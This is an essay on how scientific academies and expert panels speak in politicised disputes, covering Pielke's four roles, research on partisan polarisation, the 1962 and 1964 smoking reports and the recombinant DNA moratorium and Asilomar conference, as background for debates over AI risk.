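# How scientific bodies act in politicised disputes, and what this means for AI risk

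## How scientific bodies speak in public disputes

Scientific bodies are the academies, learned societies and appointed expert panels that speak for more than one researcher. Governments and courts ask them what the evidence shows, for instance whether a drug causes birth defects or how fast the climate is warming. Most of this work attracts little notice, but when a technical question becomes a political fight, the body has to decide whether to speak, through whom and how firmly, while each political side hopes for a particular answer. Scientists have faced these choices over smoking, recombinant DNA, missile defence, climate change and Covid-19. They now face them over AI risk, meaning mainly the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm or escapes human control. Here the choices are made harder by disagreement among the researchers themselves about how large the danger is.

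### The instruments

A scientific body or its members can stay silent or speak in one of four main ways, which differ in who picks the authors, who pays and who checks the text.

| Instrument | Who chooses the authors | Who pays | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus study: a committee's report on what the evidence supports | The academy or society | A sponsor, often a government agency | Outside experts, before release |
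| Assessment: a recurring review of a whole research literature for governments | Usually a scientific bureau, from governments' nominations | Governments, though most authors work unpaid | Outside experts and the governments themselves |
| Joint statement: a short text with signatures | Organisers draft it and signatories choose themselves | The organisers | Usually nobody |
| Expert testimony: a specialist's evidence to a court or legislature | A party to the lawsuit, or a legislative committee | In court, usually the party; in a legislature, usually nobody | Nobody beforehand; lawyers, judges or legislators ask questions |

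The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the federal government, publish detailed rules for their consensus studies. The National Academies (2016) divide the work into four stages: defining the study, choosing the committee, gathering information and drafting, and review. Staff and board members first agree with the sponsor on a statement of task, which sets the study's questions, duration and cost. They then name a provisional committee. Federal law requires the National Academies to publish the members' names, hear public comment and do their best to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Public Disclosure Requirements Applicable to the National Academy of Science* (1997). The comment period lasts 20 days (National Academies, *Provide Comments on a Project*). An expert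 with a conflict may still serve if the National Academies can find nobody else who is qualified, available and free of conflicts, but the conflict must be disclosed. Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* reports that the National Academies revised their policy in 2017 because some committee members had not disclosed relationships with industry.

Once the committee has a draft, a separate group of experts reviews it. Under the National Academies' guidelines, these reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, and they need not agree with the findings. One or two outside arbiters then check how the committee has dealt with the comments. The sponsor may not see the text until this review is over. The finished report represents the institution's position as well as the committee's, as the front matter of the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process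 for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) states. The sponsor therefore takes no part in writing the findings, but it does help set the question, and a narrow enough question can shape the findings considerably.

Assessments work similarly on a larger scale, and governments take part in the process. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces the best-known ones. A joint statement is far quicker and can appear within days of the event that prompted it, but a long list of names shows only that many people were willing to sign, not how many declined or what share of the field agrees.

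A scientific body can also stay silent as a matter of policy. *Principles and practices that guide our work* commits the National Academies to refusing projects that lack sufficient evidence, look like advocacy or would require value judgments. It also commits them not to remove or revise past reports that passed review, apart from minor corrections soon after publication. Their review guidelines, however, say that a committee may base a conclusion on a value judgment, or on its members' collective opinion, if it admits this and gives reasons. The difference matters where the evidence is thin and governments have to decide anyway, because a strict reading of the rule on refusing projects would keep the academies out of those disputes.

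### The Daubert standard

In an American lawsuit, each side hires its own experts. In federal courts, the trial judge excludes experts whose methods are unreliable, under the Daubert standard. The standard is named after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, for their sons' birth defects. Until then, many federal courts had followed a 1923 ruling that admitted a scientific technique only if its field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court replaced this test with a broader inquiry.

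The judge asks whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it bears on the facts of the case. To answer, the judge may consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory, and has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- how often the technique errs, and what standards control its use;
- whether the relevant scientific community accepts it.

No single item is decisive. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) held that judges must also screen testimony from engineers and other experts who are not scientists. A 2023 amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence made explicit that the side offering the witness must show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the test.

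General acceptance among scientists is still one of the factors judges consider when deciding whether to admit expert testimony, which is one reason a scientific body's report can carry weight in court. Admitting an expert's testimony doesn't mean the judge has found it correct. The jury decides that later, or the judge does if there is no jury. The standard binds only courts, so a congressional committee can invite any witness it likes without anyone first screening the witness's methods.

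### Pielke's four roles

Scientists can use the same instrument for different purposes. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke Jr describes four roles they can take, a scheme from his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). He illustrates the roles with a visitor to town who wants advice on where to eat. A pure scientist only describes what a healthy diet contains. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, as a hotel concierge would. An issue advocate steers the visitor towards one favourite restaurant. An honest broker describes all the restaurants so that the visitor can choose.

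Pielke thinks a democracy needs all four roles, though the pure scientist may hardly exist in practice. He does condemn a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science. He treats academy committees as the familiar example of science arbiters, and argues that committees are better than individuals at both arbitration and honest brokering, because any one person has biases and gaps in knowledge.

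The scheme depends on distinguishing two kinds of dispute. When a tornado is approaching, people share the goal of surviving and need facts about its path. When a town is arguing over abortion, no amount of facts will produce agreement, and a scientist who pretends otherwise is promoting a preference without admitting it. Jasanoff (2008), in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review of the book for American Scientist, objected that the line between the two shifts with knowledge, and that experts sometimes serve the public by helping to draw it. Jasanoff's example is the British Warnock report of 1984, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research. The limit was neither purely a fact nor purely a preference, and by narrowing the options it calmed a dispute that a full range of choices might have prolonged.

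This seems right as a criticism of treating the honest broker as an ideal for every situation. It applies much less to the rule against stealth advocacy, under which speakers need only be open about where the evidence stops and their recommendation begins.

### How a question becomes polarised

Few technical questions divide the public by party. One cause of such divisions is party cues, which are signals from political leaders about which position their side takes. People follow these cues partly to save effort and partly out of loyalty. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, a study of Canada's response to Covid-19, summarises research finding that people follow them most on new and difficult issues, where they depend on the news.

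Cues from politicians can also repel voters. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, compared American climate scepticism in nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with what party leaders were saying in the media. Scepticism moved with the leaders' messages, especially those from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republican voters were reacting against the other side, and they ran an experiment on 3,000 people to support the causal claim. If they are right, a politician who backs a scientific body can turn the other party's voters against it. Not every dispute works this way. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to political news strongly predicted conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution.

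A second explanation is identity-protective reasoning, which means judging evidence so as to stay in agreement with one's own group. This can be sensible from a selfish point of view, because one person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate but may have a large effect on that person's friendships. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) contrasts this idea with the older view that people doubt climate change because they do not understand the science.

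In one survey, 1,540 American adults rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, took a test of basic science, solved arithmetic problems and answered questions about their values. People who favoured equality and collective action rated the risk 7.4 on average, while those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom rated it 3.15. The gap was widest among people with the best science and arithmetic scores, though it should have been narrowest there if ignorance were the cause. Higher scores went with slightly more concern in the first group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the second (−0.12).

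Those correlations are tiny. Test scores account for less than 2% of the variation in concern within either group, whereas the two groups are more than four points apart on a ten-point scale. The survey also measured people only once, so it cannot show that learning science moves anyone further from the other side. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments.

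The survey pattern has held up fairly well. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found it in a different national survey for stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, but not for genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which have been controversial without becoming tied to party or religious identity. The climate result rests on only 141 respondents. So science knowledge goes with wider division, apparently only on questions that already divide political or religious groups.

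The explanation has held up less well. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), gave people a table of numbers that took some work to interpret. Numerate people did better when the table concerned a skin cream. When it concerned gun control and the correct answer went against their politics, their advantage disappeared, as if they were using their skill to protect their side. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), repeated the test on 2,355 Americans across five political topics and found that numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them. Of the ten earlier replications by independent teams that the paper cites, one reproduced the original effect, six failed to and three had mixed results. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the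 influence of Numeracy* (2024) likewise found that numeracy did not strengthen people's bias towards their own view.

In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, people were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but the claim that clever people are the most biased did not hold up. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated partisans disagree more in surveys because education may make people more confident. Tesler's result points to another possibility, that educated people follow more political news and so hear more party cues. That could widen the gap even if nobody reasoned badly.

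There is also decent evidence that partisans respond to information and arguments. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias when people interpreted a table about Muslim prayer rooms and extremism. Written instructions for the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but supplying the percentages reduced it substantially. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy), Rand and Tappin describe a larger experiment in which more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters gave opinions on policy issues after seeing their leader's position, an argument against it, both or neither. The leader's position and the argument each shifted their opinions, and the argument's effect was similar whether or not they knew their leader disagreed. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey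 and Kelly, 2024) confirmed that the results hold up under further checks. The experiment tested opinions on policies such as tariffs and the death penalty after a single message, so the finding may not carry over to a scientific dispute that has run for decades.

Information alone clearly does not end a partisan dispute, but it still moves people a little. Given this, some common advice looks too gloomy. The communication researcher Dietram Scheufele, for example, says in the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* that decades of work on motivated reasoning have thoroughly discredited the idea that more information can cure scepticism.

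### Two vaccines

The best-known example of polarisation and its absence is a comparison of the vaccines against hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer, and human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Both viruses are sexually transmitted. In the 1990s the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all children. State health officials used routine administrative rules to add it to the shots that schools require, and parents mostly heard about it from their paediatricians. It caused almost no political controversy.

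*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) traces the different course of HPV vaccination to decisions by the manufacturer, Merck. The company sought fast-track approval for its vaccine, Gardasil, which limited the first licence, in 2006, to girls and women, because only cervical cancer was serious enough to qualify. Merck then paid for a campaign to have state legislatures require the vaccine for school. It worked through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives distrusted for its positions on sex education and abortion. In Texas, Governor Rick Perry imposed a mandate by decree, reporters found that Merck had contributed to his campaigns, and the legislature overturned the order before anyone had received a shot under it. Dozens of states considered mandates in those years, but only one mandate passed. Many parents therefore first heard of the vaccine through news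 coverage of a partisan dispute about eleven-year-old girls and sex. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reported that 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series, while hepatitis B coverage had stayed around 90% throughout the dispute.

Kahan's evidence that the manner of introduction mattered comes from an experiment in which participants read arguments for and against HPV vaccination from fictional public health experts, whose apparent cultural values the researchers varied. When each argument came from the kind of expert one would expect to make it, participants split further along cultural lines. When the experts swapped sides, so that people heard the unwelcome position from someone who seemed to share their values, the split disappeared. Balanced information with no experts attached also widened the division. These results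 are good evidence that people use the messenger's identity to judge whose side a claim is on.

The case is weaker as an account of what happened to HPV vaccination in America. The experiment measured opinions about risk, not whether people got vaccinated. Kahan and Landrum write only that Merck's choices "likely" and "arguably" did the damage. They compare just two vaccines, which differ in more than their publicity. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to newborn, so a parent could accept the vaccine without thinking about a child's future sex life. The hepatitis B vaccine was also not new, since regulators had first licensed one in 1981, not in the late 1990s as Kahan and Landrum say. The biggest problem is that schools required the hepatitis B shot, so some of its 90% coverage reflects the requirement rather than parents' trust in their doctors. HPV uptake would probably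 have lagged without a requirement even if no politician had ever mentioned the vaccine. Rhode Island did add HPV vaccination to its school requirements by the quiet administrative route in 2015, so that route was open in at least one state nine years after the vaccine was licensed.

The practical complaint in both papers still holds despite these doubts. Public health experts warned at the time that the campaign would start a political fight, and no agency was responsible for acting on the warning.

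### Three measures of success

Whether a scientific body has done well in a dispute depends on what it was trying to achieve, and three outcomes need separate measurement.

The public's beliefs are accurate when they match what the evidence supports, including how uncertain it is. A campaign that leaves people more frightened than the evidence warrants fails on this measure, even if their fear leads them to support a sensible law.

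Trust in a scientific body has to be reported separately for each party, because an average can hide a collapse on one side. According to the Morgridge Institute for Research's *For effective science communication, ‘just the facts’ isn’t good enough*, the share of Republicans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell from 47% in 2000 to 28% in 2022, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 53%. High trust is good only if the body has earned it.

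Effect on policy means that a law, rule or official decision changed because of what the body said. This is usually the hardest outcome to establish, since governments often cite advice for things they meant to do anyway. Some theories link the outcomes. In the gateway belief model, for example, correcting people's beliefs about scientific agreement changes their personal beliefs, which then increases their support for action. But one outcome can easily occur without the others. Scheufele notes that American conservatives increasingly speak of "energy independence" where others say "climate change", and says that both lead to the same policies. That may be true, but a voter won over in this way has learned nothing about the climate. Policy changes can also be brief. Merck's campaign looked like a success in Texas when Perry issued his order, but the mandate was gone within months.

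## Smoking and health: the British and American committee reports of 1962 and 1964

By the mid-1950s researchers had strong evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. In 1950 British and American teams reported that lung cancer patients were more likely to smoke than comparable people without the disease. The British researchers, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, then recorded the smoking habits of 40,000 doctors, and in 1954 and 1956 they published analyses of which doctors had died. In 1957 a study group appointed by the US Public Health Service judged it beyond reasonable doubt that smoking was one cause of lung cancer. The head of the service, Surgeon General Leroy Burney, endorsed this conclusion cautiously that year and more firmly in 1959. This account is based on *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), a history written by insiders. LeMaistre and Farber sat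 on the American committee of 1964, and Shopland worked for it as a teenager, photocopying articles.

### Manufactured doubt

The cigarette companies had prepared their response by then. In December 1953 their chief executives met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from one floor below its own offices, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. On 4 January 1954 the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, hoping to reach 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, a summary in an archive of industry documents. In pledges reproduced by PBS, the companies promised to fund research under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity", advised by a board with no stake in the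 cigarette industry. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* reports that cigarette consumption fell by 6% in 1954 and then rose again.

The cigarette companies engaged in manufactured doubt, an organised effort by an interested party to make settled findings look unsettled. They rarely needed to claim that smoking was safe, because they could call for more research indefinitely. An employee of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 proposal, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The employee evidently still thought the "real facts" favoured the company. In a 1972 memo quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute, described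 the approach as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

Some of the doubters were eminent. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, and Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic raised similar objections. The tobacco industry gave such arguments far more publicity than their support among scientists warranted.

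### Two ways to appoint a committee

In Britain the initiative came from George Godber, the deputy Chief Medical Officer, who could not get the Ministry of Health to act because its chief was afraid of offending the industry and the public. Charles Fletcher, a physician, recalled in a BBC report for the 60th anniversary that he suggested a report by the Royal College of Physicians when the two discussed the problem over lunch. The College had already turned down the idea once. According to the College's *Smoke signals*, its president in 1956, Lord Brain, doubted "very much" that advising the public was part of its job. Robert Platt, who became president the next year, disagreed.

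The College set up its committee in April 1959 and approved the text in October 1961, according to a local health officer's report in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*. The College chose the nine members itself and gave the industry no say. The committee concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer and bronchitis and probably contributes to coronary heart disease. It also told the government what to do about smoking. The College launched the report in March 1962 at its first press conference, and the first 10,000 copies sold out in two days, according to the People's History of the NHS's *Smoking and Health*. Berridge (2007), in *Medicine and the Public*, sees the episode as the moment when British doctors assumed a right to address the public and the government about individual health.

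The American committee took longer to arrange. Four health organisations, including the American Cancer Society, asked President Kennedy for a commission in June 1961, and the White House declined. In May 1962 a reporter asked Kennedy at a press conference whether smoking caused cancer and heart disease. Kennedy replied that the matter was sensitive and the stock market was already in enough difficulty. Two weeks later Luther Terry, Burney's successor, announced an expert committee with Kennedy's approval.

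That July, Terry's staff met the health organisations, several federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute to review a list of about 150 scientists. Terry (1983) recalled in *The Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health* that each organisation could strike out any name without giving a reason. Nobody who had taken a public position on smoking could serve, which excluded almost everyone who had studied it. LeMaistre and colleagues cite Peter Hamill, the medical coordinator who chose the final ten, as saying that only five of 155 names came off the list, none at the request of the tobacco representatives. Hamill deliberately included two people whom the industry had nominated. Shopland told the Cancer History Project that many of the ten smoked.

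The participants also divided the work into two phases, with the committee assessing the hazard in the first and any recommendations left to the second. In Pielke's terms, Terry wanted science arbiters, whereas the British physicians had also been open advocates.

The committee's members and 155 consultants reviewed some 7,000 articles over 14 months. Tobacco companies could also submit evidence. Terry stayed out of the deliberations and later wrote that Kennedy had kept a promise to prevent political interference. According to the insiders' history, however, officials abruptly shortened the timetable in May 1963 and backed down only after the members threatened to resign together at a press conference.

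### From association to cause

Nobody could run the decisive experiment, which would have meant taking thousands of young people and making half of them, chosen at random, smoke for decades. In *Smoking and Health* (1964), the American committee accepted that statistics alone cannot prove causation and said that whether an association is causal is a matter of judgment. The committee used five criteria to make that judgment and treated none of them as sufficient on its own.

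| Criterion | Question | What the committee found for lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do different kinds of study agree? | 29 studies compared patients with other people, and seven followed men over time; almost all found the link |
| Strength | How much greater is smokers' risk? | 9 to 10 times for average smokers, at least 20 times for heavy smokers |
| Specificity | How closely does smoking go with this disease in particular? | Smoking accounted statistically for about 90% of lung cancer in men, but smokers also died more often of other diseases |
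| Timing | Did the smoking come first? | Smokers generally started long before the cancer appeared |
| Coherence | Does the link fit the other facts? | Lung cancer deaths rose after cigarette sales did, and risk rose with the amount smoked and fell after quitting |

The committee measured the strength of the association using the seven studies that followed men over time, 1,123,000 in total. It calculated that 170.3 cigarette smokers would have died of lung cancer if their death rates from the disease had matched those of non-smokers of the same age. The actual number was 1,833, or 10.8 times as many.

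A ratio that large also counts against Fisher's suggestion. If smoking were harmless and some hidden trait caused the cancer, smokers would have a higher death rate only because more of them had the trait. To explain a ninefold risk, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers had it, at least 45% of smokers would need to have it. If more than about 11% of non-smokers had it, the explanation would be impossible, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. Nobody had found any such trait. Genes also change far too slowly to explain why American lung cancer deaths rose from under 3,000 in 1930 to 41,000 in 1962, even allowing for better diagnosis and an older population.

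The evidence was not entirely consistent. In one chapter the committee wrote that all 29 comparison studies had found the link, and in another that a study of women had not. Doll and Hill had found no extra risk from inhaling, but four other studies had. Specificity was the weakest of the five criteria, though the case that smoking causes lung cancer hardly needed it. Critics could fairly ask why one habit should raise the death rate from so many diseases. The members reasonably answered that tobacco smoke contains many substances, but this amounts to saying that a cause need not be specific.

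The committee applied the same tests to coronary disease and reached a less certain conclusion. Male smokers died of it at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers. In the report's *Summaries and Conclusions*, the committee called a causal role unproven, but thought it "more prudent" to assume one than to wait for certainty. This mattered because coronary disease accounted for 45% of smokers' excess deaths and lung cancer for only 16%. The committee also classed smoking as a habituation rather than an addiction. Later Surgeons General concluded that smoking does cause coronary disease and, in 1988, that nicotine is addictive. On its main question, the committee stated plainly that cigarettes were a hazard serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action", but it didn't say what that action should be.

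### What changed, and how fast

Terry released the report on a Saturday, 11 January 1964, partly to limit its effect on the stock market and partly to get coverage in the Sunday papers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Cigarette consumption fell by 15% over the next three months, the public health scholar Kenneth Warner writes in the foreword to *Clearing the Air*, but by 5% over the whole year. Consumption had peaked at 4,345 cigarettes per adult in 1963. It didn't start falling steadily until the mid-1970s, and by 2022 it was down to 759. The share of American adults who smoke has fallen from nearly one in two before the report to about one in nine now.

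Beliefs changed much faster. LeMaistre and colleagues cite a 1962 Gallup survey in which 38% of respondents thought smoking caused lung cancer. The National Library of Medicine reports that the share of Gallup respondents who thought smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. The wording of the questions may have differed, but that can't explain an increase of more than thirty points. Millions of people had come to believe, correctly, that smoking causes cancer, and most smokers among them kept smoking for years.

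Congress required a warning on cigarette packets in 1965, and cigarette advertising ended on American radio and television in 1971. The British government took no immediate action on the College's report, though it banned television advertising of cigarettes in 1965. The Atlantic reported in 1962 that British local authorities had spent £3,624 on educational material about smoking between 1956 and 1960, while the industry spent £38 million on advertising.

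It is hard to say how much the report contributed to the long decline in smoking, because we can't observe an America without it. The timing of other events helps a little. No federal tax or law on cigarettes changed in early 1964, so the fall in smoking in those three months is the best available measure of the effect of the report and its press coverage alone. Most of that fall was soon reversed. The federal cigarette tax stayed at eight cents a packet from 1951 until 1983, although many states raised theirs. The states' large lawsuits against the companies came in the 1990s, too late to explain the first two decades of decline. The ban on broadcast advertising came shortly before the steady fall began, but the companies continued to promote cigarettes in other ways. Terry put their spending on promotion at about $300 million in 1970 and $1.5 billion a year by 1983.

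Smoking rates among doctors give a rough check on whether the evidence itself persuaded people, since doctors paid the same prices and saw the same advertisements as everyone else. According to Terry, fewer than 15% of American physicians and dentists smoked in 1983, when about a third of all adults did. This suggests that the evidence persuaded people who could follow it, though doctors may also have smoked less because they saw smokers die or because they earned more than most people.

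It seems fairly certain that the report influenced beliefs and the first federal law. Its direct effect on smoking was probably modest, and most of the later benefit came from measures it helped to justify. Warner estimates that the tobacco control campaign as a whole has prevented at least 10 million American deaths.

### What the veto bought

An opponent who was allowed to veto candidates cannot easily call the remaining members biased. LeMaistre and colleagues consider Terry's strategy masterful and report that the companies later praised its fairness. But the companies never accepted the findings, and Terry complained in 1983 that they were still calling the evidence incomplete. At most, the veto made it harder for them to accuse the committee of bias, which may have helped persuade undecided doctors, journalists and legislators.

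It is difficult to show that the 1964 report had more effect because the tobacco industry could veto committee members. The 1957 study group reached the same conclusion about lung cancer without giving the industry a veto and had little effect, which fits that explanation. But the 1964 committee also had the president's backing, more than six further years of research to draw on and a national press conference. The British report of 1962 sold out in two days, although no tobacco company had approved its authors.

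The rules also caused problems. David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School complained to the White House that the government was running "a popularity contest" instead of choosing the best scientists. A Minnesota couple wrote to ask how a committee chosen partly from the industry's nominees could be unbiased, so the effort to win the industry's trust lost some trust among people wary of the industry. The ban on public positions did more damage than the veto. Herman Kraybill, the executive director, lost the job before the first meeting after telling a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests" tobacco is a health hazard. Nobody replaced him, and Hamill did both jobs until exhaustion and three ruptured discs forced him to take medical leave. The members had to learn the field as they went, and a study that Terry had hoped to finish in six months took more than twice as long.

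These arrangements did not undermine the committee's conclusion on lung cancer because the evidence was so strong. When large studies keep finding a risk around ten times higher in smokers, almost any ten competent scientists will reach the same conclusion, whoever has approved them. The evidence on coronary disease and nicotine left more to the members' judgment, and on both the committee took a milder position than the one that later prevailed. Nothing suggests that the veto caused this, and the American Heart Association had the same right to strike names as the Tobacco Institute. But on questions as open as those, the choice of reviewers can decide the answer, so a veto could give an interested party real influence. The National Academies let outsiders comment on proposed committee members but not veto them.

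## Recombinant DNA: the moratorium, Asilomar and the Cambridge hearings

A decade after the smoking committees studied a habit that was already killing people, molecular biologists had to decide what to do about a danger from recombinant DNA that nobody had observed. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts a gene out of one organism and joins it to DNA from another, often a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. The researcher then puts the combined DNA into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides.

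Alarm about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that the instructor insisted the experiment stop, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Mertz gave it up. Two years later, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire learned how easily they could now join DNA from different sources and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy put Berg in charge of its response.

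In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, acting as a committee of the Academy, replied with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of this research, to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

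The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that science would lose some worthwhile experiments. They bore part of that loss themselves, since two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had been making plasmids of this sort. In Pielke's terms they were issue advocates, and they were open about it. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists universally observed the moratorium.

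### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later in 1975, writes in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Berg personally settled the list of about 150 participants. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

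The participants argued for three days. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause lifted without detailed restrictions. A British bacteriologist asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little. On the third evening, a group of lawyers explained negligence and liability to the scientists, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

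The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning an overwhelming majority voted to resume work with safeguards. Berg called a vote on the whole text as the lunch bell rang, and Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against it. This procedure was much looser than that of a consensus study, because scientists who wanted to do the experiments wrote the rules for them and an Academy committee reviewed the text only afterwards.

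### Matching containment to hazard

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recorded the participants' agreement that the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stronger the containment it needed. Physical containment came in four grades, from a ban on eating and drinking in the laboratory up to airlocks, compulsory showers and treated exhaust air. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory.

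A researcher who wanted to copy random fragments of human DNA in *E. coli* would need a weakened strain of the bacterium and a moderate-risk laboratory, with gloves, safety cabinets, restricted entry and air pressure low enough to stop air flowing out. Nobody would know what the fragments contained, and the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, seemed more likely than other DNA to include hidden viruses that could infect people. Once the researcher had fully characterised a fragment and found it harmless, ordinary bacteria would do, and the work could move to a low-risk laboratory when safer strains became available. Work on random fragments of frog DNA could start in a low-risk laboratory. Nobody was to copy toxin genes for the time being.

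Biological containment was the more original idea. Physical containment depends on people following the rules, but a bacterium weakened to survive poorly outside the laboratory remains weak even if someone spills it. If the two barriers fail independently, the chance of both failing is the product of their separate chances. Hypothetically, if one bacterium in a million escapes and one in a million of those survives, one in a trillion does both. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, which helps to explain why the participants also deferred work with more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

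The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. Talbot describes what followed in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The full guidelines of 1976 set four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. They applied only to researchers with NIH funding, though other federal agencies soon adopted them. In 1977, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would also have covered private companies. None reached the floor of either chamber.

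The NIH loosened its rules as evidence came in. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some altogether. It then amended the guidelines about every three months.

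Berg wrote in 2004 that researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Strict containment cannot explain that record, because most of the work came after the NIH had relaxed its rules. The sceptics at Asilomar were right to doubt the danger, although in 1975 they had little data to support their view. The majority overestimated the risk but still did well on accuracy, because they said how little they knew, asked for more research and wrote in their statement that protection should start high and change with the evidence.

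### What the organisers left out

The organisers confined the agenda to accidents, setting aside biological weapons, the genetic alteration of human beings and the ethics of the research itself. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that weapons seemed settled because of the recent Biological Weapons Convention. But the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

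The agenda also left out money. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Berg was horrified when he found out a few weeks before the meeting. Cohen and Boyer, whose work the patent covered, attended. Cobb argues that if the application had become known at the time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

There were few women at Asilomar and nobody from China or the developing world. Scientists from Merck, General Electric and other companies attended, but the people who lived near the laboratories had no representative. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, regretted the absence of ecologists "with a global point of view". Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone,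 but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants "were mostly worked up about how exciting" the work would be.

Berg defends the narrow agenda. He argues that the other questions were still far off and that the meeting had only a few days to deal with the hazard the scientists themselves had raised. Everyone there wanted the research to continue safely, so they had a reason to compromise. He doubts that the same method could settle disputes over embryo research, where people disagree about values. This is Pielke's distinction between a tornado and an abortion debate, and it seems right.

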